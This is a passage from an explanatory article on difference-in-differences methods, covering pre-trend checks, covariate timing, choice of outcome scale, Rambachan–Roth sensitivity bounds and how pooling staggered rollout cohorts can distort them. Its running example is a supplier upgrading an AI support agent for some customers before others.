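For Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, the remedy is a "universal" base period, which compares every month with the last one before treatment. Comparing each month with the one before it is still useful for spotting anticipation, which may appear as a sudden change shortly before the release. For imputation, Roth suggests plotting the coefficients from before and after treatment separately, or measuring both from the average of the months before treatment. The second option makes the pre-treatment coefficients average zero by construction, so their average is not evidence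 of parallel trends.

### Covariates that hide a pre-trend

Many analysts compare only customers with similar recorded characteristics, or covariates. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora, 2026) shows that this can artificially flatten the earlier coefficients if the covariates were measured after the earliest comparison began.

Suppose a supplier measures usage from month 1, and the early cohort starts at a similar size to the holdout but grows faster. The analyst then matches customers on their number of user accounts in month 4, which rises with usage. An early-cohort customer and its holdout match will typically have the same number of accounts because the first had a few unlucky months and the second had a few lucky ones. The matched customers therefore appear to have grown at similar rates. Their luck need not continue after month 4, so the underlying difference in growth returns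 and looks like an effect of the new version.

Arora found that the check of earlier trends depended on when covariates were measured in a published study of how automating telephone exchanges affected young women's employment as operators in US cities. Employment had been rising faster in cities that were about to automate, and without covariates the two pre-automation coefficients were −0.31 and −0.21. The published analysis controlled for city population and the number of employed young women, both measured in the same census year as the outcome, which shrank the coefficients to −0.13 and −0.06. When both covariates were measured in 1910, before the earliest comparison, the coefficients were −0.31 and −0.20. With the published covariates, the finding that automation reduced employment would hold if the later divergence in trends were up to 2.15 times as large as the largest earlier one.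 With the 1910 covariates, it would hold only up to 0.70 times.

Researchers often take covariates from the last period before each cohort's treatment or update them alongside the outcome, and both practices distort the estimated pre-trend. In a simulated staggered study with a true differential trend of 0.30, the first practice reduced the estimated pre-trend to 0.02. Bounds that allowed the later violation to be as large as the largest earlier one then missed the true effect in 87% of samples. Taking each covariate from the start of the comparison in which it is used, as Callaway and Sant'Anna's package does, avoids the distortion if shocks are independent over time.

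Of 90 recent studies that adjusted for changing covariates, 77 measured at least one too late. The harm from this varies. In the Medicaid data, measuring covariates late barely affected the pre-trend. Replacing the 2013 unemployment rate with the 2009 rate, from the peak of a recession, distorted the results more, moving the estimated effect from 0.46 to 3.72 deaths per 100,000. Arora therefore recommends using early values only for covariates whose late measurement noticeably shifts the earlier coefficients. A supplier could record account size and task mix in month 1 and begin its trend check in month 2, but a young product may have few months to spare.

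### Short product histories

The version being replaced may be only a few months old. If customers adopted it on different dates, earlier changes in their scores partly reflect that previous upgrade, so older records may not extend the period usable for checking trends.

A short history makes drift much harder to detect. Suppose each coefficient again has a standard error of 1 point. With records from months 1 to 4, a drift in cohort 1 of about 0.65 points a month would give the month-1 coefficient an even chance of being significant, and would add 2.6 points to the estimated effect by month 8. With records from only months 3 and 4, the drift must reach 1.96 points a month for the same chance of detection, and would add 7.8 points by month 8.

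*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes a test that ranks the size of the change at treatment among the sizes of earlier changes. Cohort 1 gained 0, 1 and 0 points on the holdout in the three months before its upgrade and 5 points in the month of the upgrade. The last change is the largest of the four, which would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to be the largest. With only three earlier changes, the test cannot reach the conventional 5% level, which requires at least 19.

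Daily records would supply 19 changes in under three weeks, but neighbouring days share many users, projects and outages. If the correlation between one day's score and the next is 0.8 and fades geometrically as the gap between days grows, 90 days provide about as much information about the average as 10 independent days. A 90-day period also contains at most one quarter-end and one summer holiday, however often the supplier records data.

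In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations, with 500 units and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the chance of detecting the effect fell as errors in successive periods became more correlated. It was 92% when the errors were independent, 76% when their correlation was 0.5 and 70% when it was 0.7. Short histories also make the correlation hard to estimate. With five periods before treatment and a true correlation of 0.3, the simple estimate averaged about −0.12. A supplier that used that figure to plan its study would greatly overestimate the study's precision.

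### Percentage points or log odds

Whether trends look parallel can also depend on the scale, though scale barely mattered in the eight-month example. Suppose the holdout's pass rate rises from 10% to 20% while the early cohort's rises from 50% to 60%. Both gain 10 percentage points. The log odds of a pass rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and on that scale the holdout gains 0.81 and the early cohort only 0.41.

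The two scales lead to different conclusions if the early cohort received the new version in between. If trends are parallel in percentage points, the new version had no effect. If they are parallel in log odds, the early cohort would have reached 69% on the old version, so the new one lowered its pass rate by about 9 points.

Assuming equal percentage-point changes is hard to defend when groups start far apart, because a group with a high rate has less room to rise. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) gives an example in which the estimated effect is negative under ordinary parallel trends but positive under an alternative assumption about how units move between outcomes. In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) study a Chinese curriculum reform using percentage points as the baseline, and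 report log-odds results beside them so that readers can see how much the findings depend on the choice of scale.

For rare incidents, the percentage-point assumption can imply a negative incident rate. If the holdout's incidents fall from 10 to 4 per million conversations and the early cohort starts at 3, an equal absolute change would take the early cohort to −3, while an equal proportional change would take it to 1.2. The analyst should calculate the proportion from group averages, because most customers will have no incidents and the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026) notes this advantage of assuming proportional trends without taking logs of individual outcomes.

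### When the scale does not matter

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, identify exactly when parallel trends holds for every transformation of individual outcomes that preserves their order. Let F(*y*) be the share of customers whose score on the old version would be at or below *y*. The condition is that, for every *y*:

F(*y*) treated after − F(*y*) treated before = F(*y*) comparison after − F(*y*) comparison before

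For every threshold, such as 50 or 80, the share of customers scoring below it must change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Equal changes in the average are not enough. The condition holds if treatment is as good as random, or if neither group's distribution would change over time. It can also hold if the same proportion of customers in each group have scores that follow a common, changing distribution, while the rest have scores whose distribution is specific to their group but stable. A supplier that picks its early customers deliberately while scores are rising everywhere can rarely expect any of these three situations.

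The data can sometimes rule the condition out. Suppose the share of holdout customers scoring below 50 falls from 20% to 5%, while 10% of the early cohort scored below 50 before the release. The condition would then require −5% of the early cohort to score below 50 afterwards, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna found that the condition implied negative shares in US wage data for 2007 to 2015, and rejected it. They could not reject it for 2010 to 2015, but warn that failing to reject the condition does not establish that it holds.

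For single tasks that either pass or fail, the condition reduces to ordinary parallel trends, because an order-preserving transformation only relabels the two outcomes. The pass-rate example is consistent with this because it applies the log odds to the group's rate after averaging, which the theorem does not cover. If the analyst instead records a pass rate for each customer and transforms those rates before averaging, the full condition applies.

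Earlier months may not help the supplier choose a scale. If the holdout had stayed at 10% and the early cohort at 50% throughout, their trends would have been parallel in percentage points, proportions and log odds. The supplier has to rely on what it knows about why scores change. If better help pages resolve an extra 10 requests in every 100 for both groups, percentage points are the right scale. If they instead eliminate the same fraction of each group's failures, the early cohort would have reached 55.6% on the old version rather than the observed 60%, so the new version added 4.4 points.

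## Limiting how far trends may diverge

Earlier months show how far the groups drifted apart, but they cannot establish that trends would have stayed parallel. If the supplier assumes that later drift was no more than some multiple of earlier drift, it can calculate which effects remain possible.

### Bounds in a study of gun laws

The idea comes from research on how right-to-carry laws, which let people carry guns in public, affect crime. Dozens of studies had produced no consensus. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, studied violent and property crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. They assumed limits on how much crime rates could vary across states and over time, rather than assuming that one state shows exactly what would have happened in another.

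Such limits give a range for the score cohort 1 would have had in month 5 on the old version. Suppose its score could not have moved by more than 2 points in a month. It scored 54 in month 4, so it would have scored between 52 and 56 in month 5. Its actual score was 60, so the effect is between 4 and 8 points. Suppose instead that cohort 1 could not have been more than 10 points from the holdout, which scored 64. Cohort 1 would then have scored between 54 and 74, and the effect is between −14 and 6. The supplier could also limit the difference between the two groups' changes. The holdout gained 1 point in month 5. If cohort 1's gain could have differed from that by at most 1 point, it would have scored between 54 and 56, and the effect is between 4 and 6.

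Only the limit on the difference between changes relaxes parallel trends directly. Manski and Pepper based its size on the largest departure from parallel trends before treatment. They could ignore sampling error because they had crime figures for the entire population of interest. Rambachan and Roth extended this work with other kinds of limits and with confidence sets for estimates that contain sampling error.

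### From a limit on drift to a range of effects

Rearranging Rambachan and Roth's decomposition gives the effect as τₜ = βₜ − δₜ. The coefficient βₜ comes from the data, so any limit on the differential trend δₜ also limits the effect. If δₜ lies between *a* and *b*, the effect lies between βₜ − *b* and βₜ − *a*, a range called the identified set. Under parallel trends, *a* and *b* are both zero and the set contains only βₜ.

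The relative-magnitude bound limits each change in δ after treatment to M̄ times the largest change before it:

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × maxₛ |δₛ₊₁ − δₛ|

Here *t* runs from the last untreated month onwards, *s* runs over the earlier months, and the vertical bars give the size of a change regardless of its direction.

Cohort 1's coefficients before the release were −1, −1, 0 and 0, so its largest monthly change relative to the holdout was 1 point. With M̄ = 1, the differential trend could move by up to 1 point in month 5, so the estimate of 5 becomes a range from 4 to 6. In month 6 the trend could move another point in the same direction, which gives a range from 3 to 7. The range keeps widening because the bound limits each month's change, and these changes can add up.

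| Month | Estimate | Set with M̄ = 1 | Breakdown value of M̄ | Set with smoothness bound M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | [4, 6] | 5 | [4, 6] |
| 6 | 5 | [3, 7] | 2.5 | [2, 8] |
| 7 | 5 | [2, 8] | 1.67 | [−1, 11] |
| 8 | 5 | [1, 9] | 1.25 | [−5, 15] |

*Invented data without sampling error: cohort 1 against the holdout.*

The breakdown value is the M̄ at which the set first includes zero. In month 5, monthly drift would have to be five times the largest earlier change to explain the whole estimate. By month 8, drift of 1.25 times that change would be enough if it went in the same direction every month. For the average effect over the four months, the worst-case drift is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 times M̄, so the breakdown value is 2.

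A supplier should therefore say which month its breakdown value refers to. HonestDiD, Rambachan and Roth's software package, analyses the first treated period unless the user specifies another. A supplier that kept the default would report the first month's value, 5, even if its decision depended on how the version performed after several months.

Relative-magnitude bounds suit irregular shocks that hit the groups differently but are about as large after the release as before it. An example is a bug in one industry's accounting software that sends the agent a wave of hard requests. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) studies how Google's AI-written search summaries affected visits to Wikipedia. It uses relative-magnitude bounds because, before the summaries arrived, the difference in trends between English Wikipedia and the comparison languages mostly fluctuated around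 zero and showed no steady decline.

### Drift that builds up gradually

Other differences develop slowly. Cohort 1's customers might be improving their help pages a little faster than the holdout's every month. For such cases, Rambachan and Roth propose the smoothness bound, which limits how much the slope of δ can change from one month to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

With M = 0, the differential trend must be linear, so the analyst extends the pre-trend and subtracts it from later estimates. A larger M allows the trend's slope to change.

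Between months 3 and 4, cohort 1 and the holdout changed by the same amount, so the last observed slope of the differential trend was zero. With M = 1, the slope could reach 1 point a month in month 5, 2 in month 6 and 3 in month 7. The differential trend would then reach 1, 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points. The same could happen in the other direction, which gives the sets in the last column of the table. After *h* months, the set extends M × *h*(*h* + 1)/2 points on either side of the extended line. It widens faster than the relative-magnitude set because the drift can keep accelerating.

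The months before the release also require M to be at least 1, because cohort 1's slope went from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The bounds on the effect exclude zero only if M is below 0.83 in month 7 and below 0.5 in month 8, so no smoothness bound that fits the earlier months can establish a positive effect in either month. The relative-magnitude bound does so with M̄ = 1.

M̄ is a ratio, whereas M has units, here percentage points per month per month. A supplier that believes drift is gradual but has no basis for choosing M can combine the two ideas by limiting later changes in slope to M̄ times the largest earlier change. Cohort 1's largest earlier change in slope was 1, so M̄ = 1 gives the same sets as M = 1.

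Sometimes the analyst also knows the direction of the bias. If cohort 1 hired more support staff in the month of the release, that would have raised its score on either version, so δ should not be negative. Adding this restriction to M̄ = 1 narrows the month-5 set from [4, 6] to [4, 5]. The breakdown value stays the same, because only upward drift could have produced a false gain. If a known event had instead lowered cohort 1's score, the set would be [5, 6], and the effect could not be below 5 for any M̄.

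Rambachan and Roth's framework can handle any restriction that a researcher can write as a list of linear inequalities, or as a requirement that at least one of several such lists holds. One of their examples is job training, where participants' earnings often fall shortly before they start and recover afterwards, with or without the training. A researcher could require the differential trend to fall before treatment and rise after it, and limit the recovery to some multiple of the fall.

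### Allowing for sampling error

In real data, the largest earlier change is estimated, and noise tends to exaggerate it. Even if the groups had moved exactly in parallel, the largest of several estimated changes would be above zero. Rambachan and Roth's confidence sets allow for errors in both the earlier and the later coefficients. They contain the true effect in at least 95% of samples if the differential trend satisfies the chosen restriction.

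For most restrictions, Rambachan and Roth use moment-inequality tests, which check whether the data are compatible with a list of inequalities. To test whether the month-5 effect could be 2 points, the analyst subtracts 2 from the estimate of 5, which leaves a differential trend of 3. With M̄ = 1, that trend should be no larger than the 1-point change in month 3, so the estimates violate the inequality by 2 points. If the standard error of this violation is 0.8, the violation is 2.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, and the test rejects an effect of 2. If the standard error is 1.5, the violation is only 1.3 standard errors, and 2 stays in the confidence set. The analyst repeats this for every possible effect and for every earlier change that might truly have been the largest. An effect belongs in the confidence set if the test fails to reject it for at least one of those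 changes.

Rambachan and Roth recommend a hybrid of two tests. One sets its threshold according to how far the largest violation exceeds the others. It works well when a single inequality is clearly violated but can miss cases in which two are violated about equally. The hybrid first runs the other test, which is designed for these close cases, using a tenth of the permitted error rate.

Rambachan and Roth recommend fixed-length confidence intervals when the smoothness bound is used alone. The analyst projects the drift forward from a weighted average of earlier slopes, subtracts it from the later coefficient, and makes the interval wide enough to cover both sampling error and the worst possible projection error. If the analyst uses only cohort 1's slope between months 3 and 4, the projected drift is zero and the month-5 estimate stays at 5. With M = 1, the projection can be wrong by at most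 1 point. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, the interval is 5 ± 2.65 instead of the usual 5 ± 1.96. Weighting recent slopes more heavily reduces the possible projection error, but using more months reduces noise, so the software uses the weights that give the shortest interval.

When the differential trend is a straight line, no valid 95% method could produce intervals more than 28% shorter on average. Moment-inequality tests do worse here when M is small. In simulations based on 12 published studies, their confidence sets at M = 0 extended beyond the identified set by about twice the theoretical minimum.

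Fixed-length intervals do not work for relative-magnitude bounds. These bounds limit later drift according to the size of earlier drift, which could be arbitrarily large. Because the interval's length depends on the standard errors and the restriction but not on the estimated pre-trend, it would have to be infinite to cover every possibility. Knowing the direction of the bias does not help either, since adding a sign restriction to the smoothness bound leaves the interval unchanged. Rambachan and Roth therefore recommend the hybrid test for these cases.

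The HonestDiD documentation applies both approaches to the effect of Medicaid expansion on the share of low-income childless adults with health insurance in 2014. With M̄ = 1, the confidence set runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and with M̄ = 2, it runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the breakdown value is just under 2. Under the smoothness bound, the confidence set first includes zero when M is between 2 and 3 percentage points. The documentation gives the figure as 0.03 percentage points, but it records coverage as a share between 0 and 1, so 0.03 means 3 points, and readers need the correct unit to judge whether a value of M is plausible.

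### Restaurant taxes and teachers' unions

Rambachan and Roth first apply their method to a study by the economists Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni. In July 2009, France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%, and Benzarti and Carloni compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. A joint test rejected parallel trends before the cut, mainly because the two groups diverged between 2006 and 2007.

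The main worry was that restaurants might have faced different economic shocks from other firms. Such shocks do not follow a smooth path, so Rambachan and Roth chose relative-magnitude bounds. With M̄ = 1, the 95% confidence set for the effect in 2009 was 0.07 to 0.31 in log profits, a rise of about 7% to 36%. The breakdown value was about 2. Rambachan and Roth note that France was also in a deep recession in 2009, so shocks to restaurants may well have been larger than in earlier years. For the average effect over four years, the set with M̄ = 1 was about twice as wide and included zero.

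Their other application concerns US state laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. Michael Lovenheim and Alexander Willén had studied how these laws affected pupils' employment as adults. Their main concern was that states passing such laws might already have been following different long-run trends, which made the smoothness bound a natural choice.

For the cohort that turned 18 fifteen years after a law passed, the original estimates showed lower employment among both men and women. The fall among men remained statistically significant only up to an M of about 0.01 percentage points. Among women, employment had already been declining in the states that passed laws, and the later estimate lay above the level that decline would have reached had it continued in a straight line. With M below 0.01, the confidence interval for women therefore contained only positive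 effects. A researcher who applied the same M to both sexes would have to either accept that the laws reduced men's employment and raised women's, or allow a larger M and conclude nothing about either.

Because the bound accumulates over many years, even a breakdown value of 0.01 allows the drift to depart meaningfully from a straight line. The estimate lies 17 periods after the baseline, so the departure could reach 0.01 × 17 × 18/2 = 1.53 percentage points even if the earlier slope were known exactly.

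Rambachan and Roth judged whether M = 0.01 was plausible by expressing it in terms of a possible cause of the drift. Earlier research had found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in teacher quality raised pupils' adult employment by 0.4 percentage points. If differences in school quality caused the drift, M = 0.01 would allow its slope to change each year by up to the equivalent of a fortieth of a standard deviation of teacher quality. Readers who know about schools can assess that more easily than the number 0.01 alone.

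A supplier could do the same with its own records. Suppose the agent resolves 90% of password resets and 40% of billing disputes. If billing disputes replaced password resets in 2 out of every 100 requests, the resolution rate would fall by 1 percentage point. The supplier can then check how often one group's mix of requests has shifted by that much relative to another's within a month.

### Where M̄ = 1 comes from

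M̄ cannot be estimated from the data, because nobody observes the differential trend after the release. Rambachan and Roth call M̄ = 1 a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after treatment. This value is only a convention unless there is reason, in the setting being studied, to think that shocks after the release resemble those before it.

The ranking test in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* suggests one way to interpret the convention. If the sizes of the monthly changes in δ are equally likely to occur in any order, M̄ = 1 is as reliable as a standard 95% interval only when the supplier has about 20 months of history. With cohort 1's three earlier changes, the bound has a 3 in 4 chance of holding in month 5 and a 3 in 7 chance (about 43%) of holding throughout months 5 to 8.

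These probabilities rest on a stronger assumption than Rambachan and Roth make. The ranking test allows one group to grow faster than the other, and allows the direction of the drift to change, but the distribution of the sizes of the changes must stay the same over time, including how often extreme ones occur. This assumption would fail if, for example, the supplier always changed its prices when it released a new version, because months with a release would then differ from other months.

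The meaning of M̄ = 1 also depends on which months the analyst includes. If the records began in month 3, cohort 1's only earlier change would be zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the identified set would contain only the value 5 for every M̄, and the breakdown value would be infinite. The supplier would appear to have stronger evidence because it had less data. With sampling error, the result would be less extreme because the confidence set allows for a nonzero true change in the earlier period.

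The bound also depends on the length of a period. Suppose cohort 1's 1-point gain on the holdout in month 3 happened within one week. With weekly data and M̄ = 1, the groups could drift apart by another point every week, or 4 points in the four weeks after the release. With monthly data, they could drift apart by only 1 point over roughly the same time. Breakdown values from studies with different histories or reporting periods are therefore not directly comparable.

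The earlier coefficients equal the differential trend only if customers did not react before the release. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds that allow for both anticipation and non-parallel trends, and uses the observed pre-trend to limit the size of each. Assuming some anticipation can even narrow the identified set. If cohort 1 gained its point in month 3 only because customers tidied their help pages to prepare for the upgrade, the underlying trends were parallel, and the effect compared with no upgrade would be 6 for any M̄. When there is a clear period between announcement and release, Fenaroli uses it to judge how much anticipation is realistic.

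### Shocks that hit the comparison group

The width of relative-magnitude bounds depends on the months before treatment, so an unusual event in the comparison group after treatment begins does not widen them. Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, considers this a flaw. For example, if the holdout had gained 4 points in month 5 instead of 1, and cohort 1 had gained 9 instead of 6, the estimate would still be 5 and the set with M̄ = 1 would still be [4, 6].

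Whether 5 is correct depends on what caused the jump. If something raised both groups' scores by 3 points, cohort 1 would have gained as much as the holdout anyway, and 5 is correct. If it raised only the holdout's score, cohort 1 would probably have gained the 1 or 2 points it gained in earlier months, so the effect would be 7 or 8. Even unlimited data on the two groups' scores could not distinguish these explanations.

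Leavitt proposes a bound based on what he calls discordance. The analyst compares the holdout's change after the release with every earlier change in either group, and uses the largest gap in place of the largest pre-trend. Before the release, both groups gained 1 or 2 points a month, so a 4-point gain in the holdout differs from those gains by up to 3 points. With a multiplier of 1, the set becomes [2, 8], which includes the answers under both explanations. In the original example, the holdout gained its usual 1 point, so the largest gap is 1 and the set remains [4, 6].

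The discordance bound also widens when an event affects both groups equally, even though the estimate is then correct. Leavitt accepts this because the conclusion then depends more heavily on parallel trends, whether or not the assumption has become less plausible. For an AI agent, this widening could be considerable, since a busy season or a fault in shared software can move every customer's score. If the supplier knows that an event affected all customers equally, it can make better use of that knowledge with the relative-magnitude bound. If it cannot tell, the gap between the two bounds shows how much its conclusion depends on whether the effect was equal.

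### Using probabilities in place of the worst case

Bounds treat every permitted trend alike, including one in which the groups drift apart by the maximum amount in the same direction every month. In *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, Kwon and Roth (2024) instead have the analyst specify a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible differential trends. The analyst then updates the prior using the pre-trend. The estimated effect is the later coefficient minus the drift expected under the updated distribution.

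For the French tax cut, Kwon and Roth based their prior on published research on how long industry-specific shocks to profits tend to last. The resulting 95% ranges were wider than the original confidence intervals but excluded zero in three of the four years after the cut. The estimates moved somewhat closer to zero because restaurants' earlier coefficients were mostly positive and shocks persist under this prior, so some of that advantage would probably have continued without the cut.

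The prior matters however much data the analyst collects. With more customers, the analyst could estimate the earlier drift more precisely but still could not learn how it relates to later drift. The approach is therefore only as reliable as the outside evidence for the prior, and there is little published research on how customers' results with AI agents change over time.

When the pre-trend covers many months, the analyst can estimate the prior from it. One of Kwon and Roth's models treats the monthly changes in δ as independent draws from a normal distribution. Cohort 1's earlier changes of 0, 1 and 0 average 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If these were the true mean and standard deviation, the expected drift by month 8 would be 1.3 points, the estimated effect would be 3.7, and the 95% range would run from 1.8 to 5.5. This range is much narrower than the relative-magnitude set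 of [1, 9] because independent changes partly cancel out, whereas that set allows for the worst case, in which they all add up.

Three changes are far too few to estimate an average and a standard deviation reliably. Kwon and Roth urge some caution even about their own reanalysis of the union laws, which had nine periods before treatment. Among women, they estimated an average drift of −0.24 percentage points per period, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Allowing for this drift brought the estimated effects much closer to zero.

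### Modelling the cause or the shape of the drift

If the supplier suspects a particular hidden difference between its customers, it can directly bound how much that difference influences the estimate. Suppose that 60% of cohort 1's customers and 20% of the holdout's were rewriting their help pages during month 5, and that a rewrite adds 5 points to a customer's score. The rewrites would contribute 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to the estimate, leaving an effect of 3.

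*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) develops a general version for cases in which nobody recorded the hidden characteristic. The analyst limits the bias by specifying how much of the remaining variation in customers' score changes the hidden characteristic could explain, and how much it could add to a prediction of who gets the new version. To choose realistic values, the analyst can remove a recorded characteristic such as account size, measure the loss of explanatory power, and assume that the hidden characteristic is no more important than the one removed.

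This method works even without data from earlier months, and it also applies to the separate cohort effects of a staggered rollout. It assumes that trends would be parallel among customers with the same recorded and hidden characteristics. Rambachan and Roth do not assume that any such list of characteristics exists. Bach and colleagues argue that researchers usually have one in mind, and that many find it hard to specify directly how far trends might diverge. Comparing a hidden characteristic with account size is easier to discuss with a sales team than M̄. But the comparison can badly understate the bias if the supplier never recorded the main reason for upgrading some customers first.

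*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Anteneh, 2026) extends the shape of the pre-trend instead of using bounds. The method assumes that the gap between the groups would have kept its earlier shape, whether constant, a straight line or a curve, and measures the effect as the departure from that path. The straight-line case is the same as a smoothness bound with M = 0. The analyst uses the simplest shape that the earlier data do not reject, and cohorts with longer histories can use more complex shapes. In data on Medicaid expansion, where a test clearly rejected a constant gap, the method estimated an increase in insurance coverage of about 6 percentage points.

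This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape chosen for the trend. Before the release, cohort 1 trailed the holdout by 10, 10, 9 and 9 points, and in month 8 it trailed by 4. A straight line through the last two pre-release gaps is flat and gives a month-8 effect of 5. A line fitted to all four gives 3.3. A quadratic curve through the last three bends downwards and implies that cohort 1 would have trailed by 19 points in month 8 without the release, which gives an effect of 15. Anteneh's rule would favour a simple shape here, but with only four noisy months of data, a test could rarely reject a constant gap even if the true gap was growing. Anteneh acknowledges that the data cannot test any of these extrapolations after treatment begins.

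## Why combining cohorts can invalidate the bound

So far the bounds have applied to a single cohort. A supplier with several cohorts usually wants one answer, so it averages their event-study coefficients by the number of months since each cohort's upgrade and applies a bound to the averages. Rambachan and Roth explicitly allow this. Let w(*g*) be the weight on the cohort that upgraded in period *g*, with the weights adding up to one. The averaged coefficient *r* periods after the upgrade is again the sum of an effect and a differential trend:

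βᵣ = τᵣ + δᵣ, with δᵣ = Σ w(*g*) × δ(*g*, *g* + *r*)

Here δ(*g*, *g* + *r*) is the differential trend of cohort *g* in period *g* + *r*, and Σ sums over cohorts. The confidence sets remain valid for any restriction that the averaged δ satisfies. But the usual bounds assume that later drift resembles earlier drift, and the average can be taken over different cohorts before and after the upgrade. Opposite drifts can also cancel in the average.

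### Drifts that cancel

The table below compares each cohort in the invented rollout with the holdout, relative to the cohort's last month on the old version. The cohorts are the same size, so the last column is a plain average of whichever cohorts have data.

| Months since the new version arrived | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | – | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | – | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
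| −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| **1** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| **2** | **5** | – | **5** |
| **3** | **5** | – | **5** |

*Invented data without sampling error. Bold marks months on the new version.*

Both cohorts have data for the last four months before the upgrade. The average is zero in all four, so its largest change is zero, and the identified set contains only the value 5 for every M̄. But each cohort moved by one point relative to the holdout within those months. If the supplier bounds each cohort by its own history, M̄ = 1 gives [4, 6] for each cohort's first month on the new version. The interval for their average effect is the same, because both cohorts could drift in the same direction after the upgrade.

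The two changes cancel by coincidence. Cohort 1 gained one point in month 3 and cohort 2 lost one point in month 5, and these changes line up in the table only because the upgrades were two months apart. If cohort 2 had upgraded in month 8 instead of month 7, the largest change in the average over the four shared months would have been half a point, and M̄ = 1 would have given [4.5, 5.5].

Including cohort 2's two earlier months creates a different problem. The average falls by 1 point between five and four months before the upgrade, although cohort 2's coefficient is 1 in both months. The fall appears only because cohort 1 has no data five months before its upgrade, so the average for that month leaves it out. With M̄ = 1, the set becomes [4, 6], which matches the cohort-by-cohort answer by coincidence.

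Suppose instead that, on the old version, cohort 1 would have gained one point per month relative to the holdout and cohort 2 would have lost one. Five months before the upgrade, the average would include only cohort 2's coefficient, which would be 4. A month later, cohort 1 would enter the average and offset cohort 2, bringing it to zero. The bound would therefore treat a 4-point monthly change as normal, although neither cohort ever moved by more than 1 point in a month.

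The same thing happens after the upgrade and biases the estimate. The two drifts cancel for the first two months, and then cohort 2 leaves the average because its data end. Cohort 1's drift has reached 3 points by then, so a version with no effect would appear to raise scores by 3 points. Each cohort's drift is a straight line, so a smoothness bound of M = 0 would remove it entirely if applied to each cohort separately, but the same bound applied to the four flat months that the cohorts share would project no drift and leave the 3-point bias in place.

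### Holding the comparison group fixed

In the October 2026 version of the method, Liu bounds each cohort's drift separately and then combines the cohorts. The US minimum-wage data illustrate why this order matters. The counties treated in 2007 carry between 64% and 100% of the weight in every average before treatment, but they contribute to only one year after it. The averages for the third and fourth treated years come entirely from the counties treated in 2004. An analyst who checks the averaged pre-trend is therefore mostly checking different counties from the ones used in those later estimates.

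Separating the cohorts is not enough if the analyst compares each one with all not-yet-treated customers, because that group shrinks as the rollout proceeds. Liu therefore compares each cohort with a fixed group, everyone who was still waiting when the cohort upgraded. The cohort's block bias is the difference between its trend and the group's trend had everyone stayed on the old version. The analyst can observe this bias before the cohort upgrades but has to bound it afterwards.

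In the eight-month example, cohort 1's fixed comparison group consists of cohort 2 and the holdout. When cohort 2 upgrades in month 7, the actual comparison group shrinks to the holdout alone. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two cohorts' block biases, each measured from the cohort's last month on the old version, the bias in cohort 1's month-7 estimate is:

δ₁,₇ = Δ₁,₇ + w₂ × (Δ₂,₇ − Δ₂,₄)

The weight w₂ is cohort 2's share of the combined size of cohort 2 and its comparison group. Cohort 2 and the holdout are the same size, so w₂ is one half. Cohort 2 lost a point relative to the holdout between months 4 and 6. Removing it from cohort 1's comparison group in month 7 therefore lowered cohort 1's not-yet-treated estimate by half a point, from 5.5 to 5.0.

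The formula turns bounds on the block biases into a range of effects. With M̄ = 1, cohort 1's block bias could reach 3 points in either direction by month 7. Cohort 2 had already lost a point since month 4 and could lose another or regain the first, so its term lies between −1 and 0. The total bias is therefore between −4 and 3 points, and the estimate of 5 becomes a range from 2 to 9. The imputation estimate for the same month is 5.7 but gives the same range. Liu proves that these two estimators give the same range whenever the analyst limits changes in the block biases, as relative-magnitude and smoothness bounds do.

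The weights are smaller when later cohorts are small relative to the customers still waiting. In the minimum-wage data, they are 0.102 for the 2006 counties and 0.298 for the 2007 counties. A supplier with a large enough holdout can avoid the adjustment by using only the holdout for comparison. As Fenaroli notes, analyzing any one cohort then becomes an ordinary single-cohort problem. But averaging the resulting coefficients before bounding them would still mix cohorts.

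### Coverage when cohorts drift differently

Liu tested both approaches on simulated data with no treatment effect. The main simulations copied the structure of the minimum-wage study, with 2,284 units, seven periods and three treated cohorts, and Liu ran each setting 1,000 times. Every cohort's drift stayed within a smoothness bound. Liu first applied that bound to each cohort separately. For the averages, Liu then used a bound that gave an identified set of the same width.

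| How the cohorts drifted | Cohort by cohort, all noise levels | Averages, double noise | Averages, baseline noise | Averages, half noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 95.1–95.8 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.9 |
| Same direction, different slopes | 95.1–95.8 | 87.8 | 68.4 | 22.7 |
| Latest cohort opposite to the others | 95.1–95.8 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Coverage of 95% confidence sets from the hybrid test, in per cent. Each figure is the lowest coverage of any effect that the cohort-level bound allows.*

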